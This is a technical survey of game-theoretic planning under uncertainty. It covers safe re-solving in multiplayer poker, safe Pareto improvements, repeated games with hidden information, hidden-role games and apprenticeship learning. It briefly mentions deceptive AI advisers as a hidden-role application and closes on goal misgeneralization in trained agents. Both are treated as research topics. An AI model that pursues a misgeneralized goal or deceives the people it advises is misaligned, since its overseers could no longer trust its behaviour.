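Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that an exact solver took 1.1 seconds on three-player Kuhn poker with a four-card deck but couldn't finish the five-card version in eight hours. CFR can run on larger games, but with three players it is no longer guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. On the five-card version, it improved quickly for several hundred iterations and then got significantly worse.

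A program for a large multiplayer game therefore has a strong reason to refine its blueprint during play. In two-player zero-sum games, safe re-solving can do this without raising exploitability, because the opponent can gain only what the planner loses. With three players, one opponent can also gain what another loses, and a check on the losing opponent won't detect that gain.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, illustrate this with a very small game. The planner chooses between an old action and a new one, opponent J chooses to stay or leave, and opponent K has no choice to make:

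| | Planner | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old action, whatever J does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New action, J stays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| New action, J leaves | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, the planner uses the old action and J stays, so no player can gain by changing strategy. Suppose re-solving switches the planner to the new action. The planner still gets 0, but J now loses 1 to K and would gain 1 by leaving. The usual safety check, which tests whether J can get more than in the blueprint, does not detect this because J can still get at most 0. The only warning sign is that K gets 1 more than in the blueprint, so a planner has to check every opponent to discover that its change has harmed one of them.

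Li and Huang measure the quality of a set of strategies by its gap, the most that any single player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The gap is zero in equilibrium. If $\sigma^0$ is the blueprint and $\sigma^1$ is the result after player $i$ re-solves the subgame $S$, they prove that

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1)\le\text{Gap}(\sigma^0)+A_i^S+\varepsilon_i+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

The four added terms are:

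- $A_i^S$, how much more the planner could have earned inside the subgame against the blueprint's opponents than its own blueprint strategy earned.
- $\varepsilon_i$, the part of that extra value that the new strategy still fails to collect.
- $\sum_q M_q$, the total over all opponents $q$ of what each could gain, beyond its promised value, by a best response inside the subgame.
- $\Theta$, a limit on how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero whenever the payoffs always add up to the same amount, as they do in poker when the house takes no cut.

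In the game with J and K, $M_K=1$ and the other terms are zero, so the bound equals the actual increase of 1. Re-solving can still produce a bad strategy, so the program can calculate the bound after each re-solve and keep the blueprint if the possible increase is too large. This takes one best-response calculation per opponent inside the subgame.

The experiments compared three ways of re-solving on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, with 56 updates per method in Kuhn and 540 in Leduc. An update counted as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes:

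| Game and method | Harmful updates | Updates the check accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn, standard opt-out method | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn, opt-out method with corrected beliefs | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc, best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc, standard opt-out method | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc, opt-out method with corrected beliefs | 2% | 87% |

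The check, which used a sharper form of the bound, rejected every harmful update. It also rejected many harmless ones, particularly in Kuhn poker. In six-player Kuhn poker, best-response updates were always harmful, and updates from both opt-out methods were harmful 36% of the time. A typical opt-out re-solve took 170 minutes in that game, and the check added 27 seconds.

The proof for the opt-out method fails with two or more opponents because the method starts the subgame with a single chance draw. An opponent's options are valued correctly only if that draw weights each position by how likely everyone except that opponent was to reach it. Each opponent therefore needs a different set of weights, and in these tests no single draw worked for all of them.

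"Harmful" here means further from equilibrium, which doesn't imply a lower security level. Li and Huang give a two-player example in which J can leave and take 1 point from the planner, or enter a subgame where the planner chooses between 0 and winning 1 point. Under the blueprint, J enters and the planner chooses 0. After re-solving, the planner chooses to win the point. This raises the gap from 1 to 2, because J now loses 1 and could have gained 1 by leaving. But the planner earns more, and its security level, or worst-case result, is still a loss of 1, since J can always leave. The 80% and 12% figures therefore don't measure how often re-solving lowered a player's security level.

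### What Pluribus proved by playing

Pluribus (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) beat professional players at six-player no-limit hold'em without any such certificate. It learned a blueprint by self-play and refined it during each hand, with no proof that either step was safe. When re-solving, it weighted the possible positions in the same way as the method with corrected beliefs. That method was harmful in 20% of the updates in three-player Kuhn and 2% in Leduc.

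Those percentages can't be carried over to hold'em because it is a vastly larger game. Pluribus also couldn't simply have added Li and Huang's check, because their theorem covers subgames that the planner searches to the end, and Pluribus stops earlier and estimates the rest. An opponent's best response may then fall outside the behaviour the estimates allow for, and the check could miss some of the harm. Extending the theorem to these searches is the main problem Li and Huang leave open.

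MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good poker players, human or machine, stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into two-player contests. Their Leduc results fit this conjecture, but nobody can yet check it directly in hold'em. Pluribus's human opponents each played for their own chips, so those matches provide little evidence of how much it could lose to two players working together against it.

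### Safe Pareto improvements

None of these methods determines which equilibrium players should choose. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a way to reduce the damage from a bad choice without determining the right one. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In their setting, people delegate a game to representatives, such as computer programs, and by default tell them to play as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether these people can jointly give other instructions that are sure to leave each of them at least as well off as the default would, however the representatives play.

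Suppose two representatives compete for a prize. Each may come armed or unarmed, and each may demand the prize or yield. If both are armed, the owners' payoffs are:

| | Other demands | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

When an armed representative meets an unarmed one, the armed one's owner gains 5 and the other owner loses 5, whatever either representative demands. If both are unarmed, the payoffs are those in the table, except that a clash between two demands gives each owner 1.

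By default both representatives come armed, because even yielding while armed is better than anything an unarmed representative can do. There are then two equilibria in which one representative demands and the other yields. If each aims for the equilibrium that favours its owner, they clash and both owners lose 5.

The owners can instead agree to send unarmed representatives and instruct them to choose as if a clash still gave each owner −5. The representatives then face the same decision as before, so they clash whenever armed representatives would have, but each owner gets 1 from a clash instead of −5. All other results are unchanged. The owners don't need to know how likely a clash is. If the representatives play the equilibrium in which each demands with probability 1/6, the average payoff rises from 5/6 to 1. If they are certain to clash, it rises from −5 to 1.

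The promise is only that no owner will do worse than under the default. An owner whose representative would always have yielded to a demand still gets 0. The promise also depends on several assumptions:

- The representatives never use options that are always worse than another, and removing those options doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options.
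- The owners can agree on the instructions and rely on each other to follow them.

An owner can gain a lot by breaking the agreement and secretly sending an armed representative, which wins 5 against an unarmed one. Even an unarmed representative could cheat by acting on the true payoffs and always demanding. Against an opponent who demands one time in six, this would raise its owner's average from 1 to about 1.83 and lower the other owner's to 1/6, which is worse than the 5/6 the other owner would have averaged with no agreement. The improvement is safe even if the owners are unsure how honest representatives will choose, but they need some way to verify the instructions.

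The agreement may also change the default it uses as its baseline. If owners know in advance that clashes will do little harm, each has a reason to pick a representative that demands more often. An owner with a cautious representative could then end up with less than if nobody had expected an agreement.

The selection problem can return in the choice of agreement. Instead of giving both owners 1 after a clash, an agreement could give one of them 2 and the other 0. Both would still do better than −5, so this is also a safe improvement. If the owners can't agree on which agreement to adopt, they are left with the default.

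## Other players with hidden goals

A player who doesn't know what the others want can't predict how they will behave. For example, a stranger in a negotiation may want a deal or may only want to waste time, and the other negotiator can't tell which from the negotiation itself.

In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to fit hidden goals into an ordinary game. Each player has a type, which covers its private characteristics, including its goal. Chance draws the types at the start, and each player sees only its own. All players assign the same probabilities, called the common prior, to this draw, and each knows that the others do too. A hidden goal then works like a hidden card, and an equilibrium specifies what every type of every player would do.

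### When the prior is wrong

A prior over other players' goals may be wrong, because goals aren't drawn from a known distribution. In poker, the prior over hidden cards is right because everyone knows what is in the deck.

In the four-leaf tree from the first section, going right earns Max 9 if Min is friendly and 2 if Min is hostile, while going left always earns 3. If Max believes that 90% of strangers are friendly, Max goes right, but this averages only 2.7 if the true share is 10%. Experience can correct this error unless Max's prior gave the true goal zero probability.

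A prior can also fail because it isn't common to all the players. Suppose a planner chooses whether to share or guard its resources while a stranger chooses whether to help or withdraw. Guarding earns the planner 3. Sharing earns it 9 if the stranger helps and 2 if the stranger withdraws. A hostile stranger always withdraws. A friendly one earns 4 by helping a planner who shares, 0 by helping a planner who guards, and 1 by withdrawing.

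The planner thinks the stranger is 90% likely to be friendly, so it shares. The stranger is friendly, but thinks the planner puts that chance at 10%. At 10%, sharing would earn the planner at most 2.7 on average, so the stranger withdraws, expecting the planner to guard. The planner was right about the stranger's goal, but it gets 2 because it misjudged what the stranger thought the planner believed.

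### When the planner knows its own payoffs

A maximin strategy avoids these problems because the planner can find one knowing only its own payoffs and what the others can do. Guarding earns 3 whatever the stranger believes or wants, even if the stranger has a goal nobody has thought of.

The bound may be needlessly low. If 99% of strangers are friendly, going right in the tree averages 8.93 points, so a maximin player gives up almost 6 per game to protect itself against the other 1%.

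*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a self-driving car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 metres per second but in only one direction. A robust planner guards against everything that either could do. Its guarantee depends on how fast people can move, not on where they want to go, but this caution makes the car slow and hesitant.

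The Deception Game planner narrows the worst case as it observes the person:

1. It keeps a probability for each type and updates it as the person moves.
2. It sets aside any type whose probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.
3. It guards against the worst move available to any remaining type, and brings a type back if its probability recovers.
4. It includes future updates in its plan, so it prepares for a person who moves in a misleading way now to cause a collision later.

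If $b(\theta)$ is the current probability of type $\theta$ and $U_\theta$ is the set of moves open to that type, the planner guards against

$$\hat U=\bigcup_{\theta:\;b(\theta)\ge\varepsilon}U_\theta .$$

Hu and colleagues prove that the car can reach its destination safely from every starting point the calculation marks as safe, provided that the person never makes a move outside $\hat U$. A move that only a set-aside type could make breaks this condition. With $\varepsilon=0$ the planner never sets a type aside, so the method becomes the robust one.

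They compared it with the robust planner and two others. The optimistic planner considers only the most likely type. The contingency planner sets unlikely types aside but doesn't plan for future changes in its probabilities. These are the shares of 1,000 trials in which the car hit the person or left the road:

| Simulation | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
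| Small model, condition holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Small model, condition broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Large model, hostile person, condition holds | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Large model, hostile person, condition broken | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Large model, person walking to a destination | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

In the small model, which a computer can solve to high accuracy, the results match the theory. While the condition held, the new planner took 4.73 seconds on average, close to the optimistic planner's 4.49 and well below the robust planner's 6.27.

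The large model needs reinforcement learning to find an approximate solution, and the proof doesn't cover approximations. Even the robust planner failed on this model in up to 22.3% of trials and usually ran out of time in the rest. The 36.4% figure shows how much the condition matters when the other person is hostile and ignores it.

The planner can also act to find out a person's type. In one run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to stay ambiguous. The car steered left, and the person responded with a move that showed they were a pedestrian. The car then passed safely in front of them.

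### When only one side knows the game

In the driving example, the car's own payoffs are known, but in a zero-sum game, a player who doesn't know the opponent's goal doesn't know its own payoffs either. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this case in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on repeated disarmament talks.

In their model, chance picks one of several zero-sum games, using a prior that both players know. Only player 1 learns which game it is. Both then play that game for many rounds and see each other's actions, but player 2 doesn't see the payoffs.

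Suppose there are two games, A and B, and A has probability $p$. Each cell gives player 1's payoff in A, then in B:

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The non-revealing value $u(p)$ is what one round would be worth if player 1 didn't know the game either. Both players would then face the average table, which has $p$ in the Top-Left cell, $1-p$ in the Bottom-Right cell, and 0 elsewhere. Player 1 would choose Top with probability $1-p$ and earn $p(1-p)$ on average against either column. Player 2 can prevent player 1 from averaging more than this, so $u(p)=p(1-p)$.

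Player 1 can earn this much in every round by ignoring what it knows. When the two games are equally likely, that is 1/4 per round, or 25 points over 100 rounds. If player 1 instead always chose Top in A and Bottom in B, its first move would reveal which game was being played. It would average half a point in the first round if player 2 chose a column by tossing a coin, and nothing afterwards, because player 2 would then choose the column that gives player 1 zero.

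If each 1 becomes −1, the non-revealing value is $-p(1-p)$, so player 1 loses a quarter of a point per round by hiding the game when A and B are equally likely. Player 1 does better by choosing Bottom in A and Top in B. This reveals the game at once, but player 1 gets 0 in every round, which is the highest payoff in either table.

### The concavification theorem

Player 1 can also reveal part of what it knows, for example by making a certain opening move more often in one game than in the other. After seeing the move, player 2 revises its probability for A. Player 1 can produce any spread of revised probabilities that averages to the prior. If it then hides the rest of its information, it earns the average of $u$ over the revised probabilities.

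The best such average is the concavification of $u$, written $\operatorname{cav}u$. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$, where concave means that a straight line between two points of the graph never rises above the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that player 1 can't do much better. As Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, states the theorem, the total value of $N$ rounds is

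$$V_N(p)=N\operatorname{cav}u(p)+O(\sqrt N),$$

where the last term is at most a constant times $\sqrt N$. Per round, the error is therefore of order $1/\sqrt N$.

In the first example, $p(1-p)$ is already concave, so $\operatorname{cav}u=u$ and player 1 should hide everything. With the signs reversed, $u$ is convex and equals 0 at both ends, so its concavification is 0 everywhere. Player 1 achieves this value by revealing everything.

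The error term can reflect a real gain for the informed player. In 1971 Shmuel Zamir found a game in which $u$ is 0 for every prior, yet the informed player's total winnings grow in proportion to $\sqrt N$. The player gains from its knowledge in a match of any length, but the average gain per round shrinks as the match gets longer.

In other games, the informed player's total gain is bounded. Sandomirskiy discusses a market in which one trader, the insider, knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1. In each round, both traders name a price, and the higher bidder buys one unit from the other. If any price is allowed, the insider's total profit over $N$ rounds grows as $\sqrt N$. If prices must be multiples of a smallest currency unit, the profit stays below a fixed limit however long trading lasts, because the insider can't use the information without moving the price by at least one unit, which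 soon reveals it.

### How the uninformed player protects itself

Player 2 needs a strategy that works without knowing how player 1 turns its information into actions. Tossing a coin each round isn't good enough in the first example, because if the game is A, player 1 can always choose Top and win half a point per round on average, twice the game's value.

The solution uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. He called a set of lists approachable if a player can make their average payoff converge to the set, whatever the opponent does. In *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, Perchet (2018) uses approachability to prove the concavification theorem, including when player 2 sees only random signals about player 1's actions.

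Player 2 keeps two running averages: what it has lost per round if the game is A, and what it has lost per round if the game is B. When the games are equally likely, it tries to keep both at or below 1/4:

1. After each round, it calculates how far each average is above 1/4. Call these excesses $e_A$ and $e_B$, and count an average below 1/4 as an excess of 0.
2. If both excesses are 0, it can choose anything.
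3. Otherwise it chooses Left with probability $e_B/(e_A+e_B)$.

If only A's average is too high, player 2 always chooses Right, which makes its loss in A zero. If both averages are too high, player 2 weights the two games by their excesses, $e_A$ and $e_B$, so the weight on A is $w=e_A/(e_A+e_B)$. Whether player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2's weighted expected loss is $w(1-w)$, which is at most 1/4. The averages therefore drift back towards the target.

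Blackwell's theorem limits the expected squared distance from the target after $n$ rounds to $4B/n$, where $B$ is the largest squared length of a payoff list. Here $B=1$, so the expected distance is at most $2/\sqrt n$. This bound is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. Player 2's expected average loss over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 0.27 in either game, against any strategy.

For other priors, player 2 aims for different limits, $(1-p)^2$ in A and $p^2$ in B. If A has probability 0.9, the limits are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.09 under that prior. These limits hold in each game even if the prior is false, but a false prior can make them a bad choice, since player 2 may lose 0.81 per round if the game is B. A player 2 who doesn't trust the prior can aim for 1/4 in both games without knowing how likely each one is, as long as the true game is one of the two.

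### Other payoff rules and other kinds of ignorance

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends half of the theorem to any payoff rule whose result never changes when finitely many rounds are changed. Such rules include the long-run average and a test of whether successes stay above a certain frequency, but not discounted payoffs. The most the informed player can guarantee is still $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, and the player needs to reveal information only once, at the start, to guarantee it.

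The other half fails, because the uninformed player may be unable to hold it to that amount. In their example, games A and B are equally likely, and the players take turns choosing L or R forever. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Long-run behaviour | Payoff in A | Payoff in B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 never stops returning to L | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 eventually gives up L, but player 1 doesn't | −2 | 1 |
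| Both eventually give up L | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/4 by revealing part of what it knows. If the game is B, player 1 announces this half the time through an opening move, then always chooses L and earns at least 1. In all other cases it always chooses R. Player 2 then assigns A probability 2/3, and player 1 averages 0 whether or not player 2 keeps returning to L. The announcement comes in a quarter of all plays, so the overall average is at least 1/4.

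Yet player 2 has no strategy that is sure to keep player 1 below 1/2. Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy, and let $q$ be the probability that player 2 would keep returning to L if player 1 always chose R. In A, player 1 always chooses R and averages $-q$. In B, it chooses R until it can predict with near certainty whether player 2 will keep returning to L, then stays with R if so and switches to L if not. This averages at least about $1+q$, so player 1 averages about 1/2 across the two games. The game therefore has no value. Player 2 can hold player 1 to about 1/4 whatever strategy player 1 uses, but only if player 2 knows that strategy.

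Even with ordinary averages, the theorem requires one player to know everything the other knows about the game. Aumann and Maschler showed that if each side has its own secret, the infinitely repeated game may have no value. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir later proved that the values of finite games still approach a limit as the games get longer (Gensbittel and Renault, 2018, *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*). Sylvain Sorin and Zamir found in 1985 that this limit may not exist if player 1 knows the game but not what player 2 believes about it, so a common prior matters even when the players' interests are exactly opposed.

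### Secret teams

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a team that wants the others to lose. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a general theory of such games in *Hidden-Role Games*, and also apply it to networks with hacked computers and to AI advisers that may be deceptive. Each game has a good team, usually the majority, and a bad team. The bad players know everyone's role, but the good players generally don't.

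Suppose three players each get a card, two marked Good and one marked Bad. After a public discussion, everyone votes for a winner. If a player gets at least two votes, that player's team wins. Otherwise, the bad player wins. The good players can win two-thirds of the time by agreeing in advance to elect player 1. They can't do better, because the bad player can behave exactly like a good one during the discussion.

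This assumes that the bad player knows the good team's strategy before choosing its own. If the bad player had to commit first, the good players could pick a long random passphrase and all announce it at the same moment. The bad player couldn't have planned to say the same phrase, so the announcement would reveal who the bad player is, and the good team would always win. The good team's value is therefore 2/3 if it commits first and 1 if it commits second, whereas a minimax theorem would require these values to be equal. Carminati and colleagues prove that when players can also talk privately, committing second always gives the good team as much as it would get if the roles were public.

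They define the value with the good team committing first, because a passphrase wouldn't work in a real game. If the players agreed on one before the cards were dealt, the future bad player would know it too, and after the deal the good players wouldn't know whom to tell.

However, an accidental detail that has nothing to do with the rules can give the good players a shared secret. Suppose one Good card is red and the other is blue, and each good player announces the colour of their card. The bad player has to copy one of the colours or refuse to name one. If two players announce the same colour, the player who announced the other colour is good. If somebody names no colour, the other two players are good. The good team now always wins.

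### Solving hidden-role games

Carminati and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game when the number of players is fixed and three conditions hold:

- Players can send private messages.
- The bad players are fewer than half.
- The bad players act as one, sharing everything they see.

The method starts by imagining a mediator that everyone knows is on the good team. Good players tell the mediator what they have seen and do what it recommends. Bad players can lie, but only by reporting something a good player could have reported, since anything else would expose them. This leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the bad team, which standard methods such as linear programming or CFR can solve. Finally, the players replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets a group compute something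 together without revealing their inputs to each other. This works as long as more than half of the players follow the protocol, even if the rest have unlimited computing power.

The problem is NP-hard without private messages and coNP-hard without coordination among the bad players, so an efficient general method is unlikely in either case.

Private messages can also make the good team much stronger. In one game, five players, one of them secretly bad, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the good team wins only if all five choices match. The good team wins 1/16 of the time with public discussion or none, 1/6 with private messages, and 1/2 if the roles are public. In the version with private messages, a mediator draws at random from the 12 ways to assign the choices so that at most one differs from the rest, then privately tells each player which to make. A bad player told to choose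 0 can't tell whether the others are all choosing 0, all choosing 1, or split.

If the good team would always win a game with public roles, hiding the roles can reduce its chance of winning to the probability of the most likely team assignment, but no lower. With two bad players among five, that chance can be as low as 10%, when all ten possible assignments are equally likely. The good team can secure this 10% chance by guessing an assignment and playing as if the guess were correct.

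### Avalon

The board game Avalon has two bad players when five or six people play. The group sends some of its members on up to five missions, and the good team needs three successful missions to win. Any bad player on a mission can make it fail. Some versions add special roles. Merlin is a good player who knows who the bad players are, but the bad team also wins if it correctly guesses Merlin's identity at the end of the game. Mordred is a bad player whose role is hidden from Merlin. Percival is a good player who knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, a bad player, but can't tell which is which.

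The five-player game has at least $10^{56}$ information sets. By simplifying the mediator game, Carminati and colleagues calculated the good team's exact chance of winning against the best possible bad team:

| Special roles | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
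| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.558 | too large to solve |

With no special roles, five-player Avalon has a value of 0.3 for the good team, three times the worst case for a game of that size. Adding only Merlin raises this to 2/3, the highest possible value, because the bad team can always guess at random which of the three good players is Merlin and be right a third of the time.

With two Mordreds, Merlin sees no one but still helps the good team in the missions. The good team wins 27.8% of five-player games, compared with 0.3 × 2/3 = 20% if Merlin's presence made no difference to the missions. The win rate is higher because one good player has a different card from the others, which helps in the same way as the coloured cards in the election.

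Avalon players talk in public and don't run cryptographic protocols, so these figures don't describe ordinary play. For games with only public discussion, it isn't known whether any algorithm can calculate the good team's value in finite time.

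## Planning when the agent's own goal is uncertain

A planner may act for someone whose wishes it doesn't fully know. For example, a program that shops for a household may know what the household bought last month but not why. It then doesn't know its own payoffs, so it can't compute a maximin strategy in the usual way.

One approach is to treat the unknown goal as an adversary's choice, much as robust planners treat unknown probabilities. The uncertainty set then contains goals instead of probabilities, and the difficulty is deciding which goals to include.

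### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

Suppose a person buys a lottery ticket every week. They may enjoy gambling and be good at getting what they want. They may want money and misjudge the odds. Or they may hate lottery tickets and always do the opposite of what they want. Watching for more weeks can't separate these explanations, because each predicts another ticket.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, since $p$ can be a planner that produces $\pi$ for any reward function.

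Researchers already knew of two milder problems with inferring goals from behaviour, which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh classified in 2016. First, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so an observer can't detect the change from optimal behaviour. Second, two different goals can recommend the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. The new problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

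A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy. A planner that can't rule out any goal can't guarantee regret below half of the largest possible. Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap, $M$, between the best and worst policies. A policy with regret $r$ under $R$ has regret $M-r$ under $-R$, which reverses the sign of every reward. One of these two numbers must be at least $M/2$. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

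The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a very short program recovers the behaviour from the pair. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
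- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic pair also has to describe human biases, so it is probably more complex than these. Every realistic pair $(p,R)$ has an opposite that is about as simple, with the goal $-R$ and a planner that reverses the goal before pursuing it. Choosing pairs for their simplicity therefore can't even establish whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

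This part of the argument is not fully formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it can't get from their behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A worst-case planner needs them too. If its set of possible goals contains $-R$ for every $R$, any plan that scores well under one goal scores equally badly under the opposite goal, so the planner has little basis for choosing between plans.

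### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose the planner has narrowed the possibilities to two goals. It can act or do nothing:

| | Payoff under goal 1 | Payoff under goal 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A planner using maximin chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff, so it does nothing. A planner using minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best payoff available under the same goal. Acting has a regret of at most 1 point, while doing nothing can have a regret of 10, so this planner acts. If the −1 payoff becomes −100, the largest regret from acting rises to 100 and the planner does nothing under both rules.

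This assumes that the planner has to pick one option. If it can randomise, it minimises its worst-case regret by acting with probability 10/11 in the first case and 1/11 in the second. A maximin planner still never acts in either case.

Neither rule uses the probability of each goal. Minimax regret also has the weakness that adding an option can change the planner's choice even if the planner doesn't choose the new option. Suppose the planner gets a third option with a value of −20 under goal 1 and 20 under goal 2. The largest regret is now 21 for acting, 20 for doing nothing and 30 for the new option, so the planner switches from acting to doing nothing.

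Both rules also compare payoffs across goals, so the first of Amin and Singh's problems affects them. Multiplying goal 2's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves its preferences unchanged but can change what the rules choose. Multiplying them by 100 turns the −1 into −100 and reverses minimax regret's choice. Adding 5 to them instead gives acting a worst payoff of 4 and doing nothing a worst payoff of 0, so maximin chooses to act. Neither rule's choice means much unless the goals' payoffs are on a common scale.

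### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

One way to make goals comparable is to measure every plan against the same existing behaviour. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses an expert's behaviour as this baseline, for an apprentice that can watch the expert but doesn't know how that behaviour is scored.

The apprentice does know which features of a situation matter, such as speed and safety, and that more of each is better. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Let $\mu(\psi)$ be the list of average feature totals under the apprentice's strategy $\psi$, and $\mu_E$ the same list for the expert. The apprentice solves

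$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big],$$

as if an adversary picked the weights $w$ to make it look as bad as possible beside the expert.

Suppose the expert totals 6 for speed and 4 for safety. One policy available to the apprentice totals 10 and 2, and another totals 5 and 9. Compared with the expert, the first gains 4 on speed and loses 2 on safety, while the second loses 1 on speed and gains 5 on safety. Either could turn out worse than the expert. An apprentice that picks between them with a coin toss gains an average of 1.5 on each feature, so it beats the expert by 1.5 whatever the weights are.

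The value $v^*$ can't be negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert, and the minimax theorem lets the two sides choose in either order. The game is too large for an ordinary linear program, since every deterministic policy is a separate option, so Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm like Hedge:

1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Find a policy that is nearly optimal for the current weights.
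3. Shift weight towards the features on which this policy does badly compared with the expert.
4. Repeat, then choose at random among all the policies found and follow that one throughout.

Given enough demonstrations and rounds, the apprentice's true value is, with high probability, at least

$$V(\text{expert})+v^*-\varepsilon.$$

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples the number of rounds.

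The proof doesn't require the expert to be rational. The apprentice uses the expert's behaviour as a standard and doesn't try to infer a goal from it, which avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But the guarantee is weak if the expert performs very badly, because the standard is then easy to meet.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. They compared it with an earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that matches the expert's feature totals:

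| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic apprentice of the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, slow and trying to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-theoretic apprentice of the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
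| Game-theoretic method with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

A reckless expert can make the apprentice less safe than pure maximin. The fast expert's apprentice crashed once every two seconds, although the same method avoided crashes when it had no expert. The true reward might depend on speed alone, so driving more slowly than the expert would violate the guarantee that the apprentice does at least as well as the expert.

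The apprentice improves on the experts because it is told that speed is good and crashes are bad. If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including it with both signs. Doing this for every feature reduces $v^*$ to 0, so the apprentice can only mimic the expert. If the designer gets a sign wrong or leaves out something important, the true goal is outside the set and the apprentice may do worse than the expert. When the features describe the reward only approximately, the possible shortfall grows with the size of the error and the length of the planning horizon.

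### Learning the wrong goal in training

So far the planner has lacked a description of its goal. A designer can also be uncertain about what a trained agent is pursuing, because the agent may have learned a different goal from the intended one even if the designer can score its behaviour correctly.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in simulated mazes, where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, may learn to go to the corner instead. It will score well until someone moves the cheese, and then it will run skilfully to the wrong place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves two theorems about when this can happen.

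They divide the mazes, or levels, into two types by comparing the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal. Total scores run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ of those in later use.

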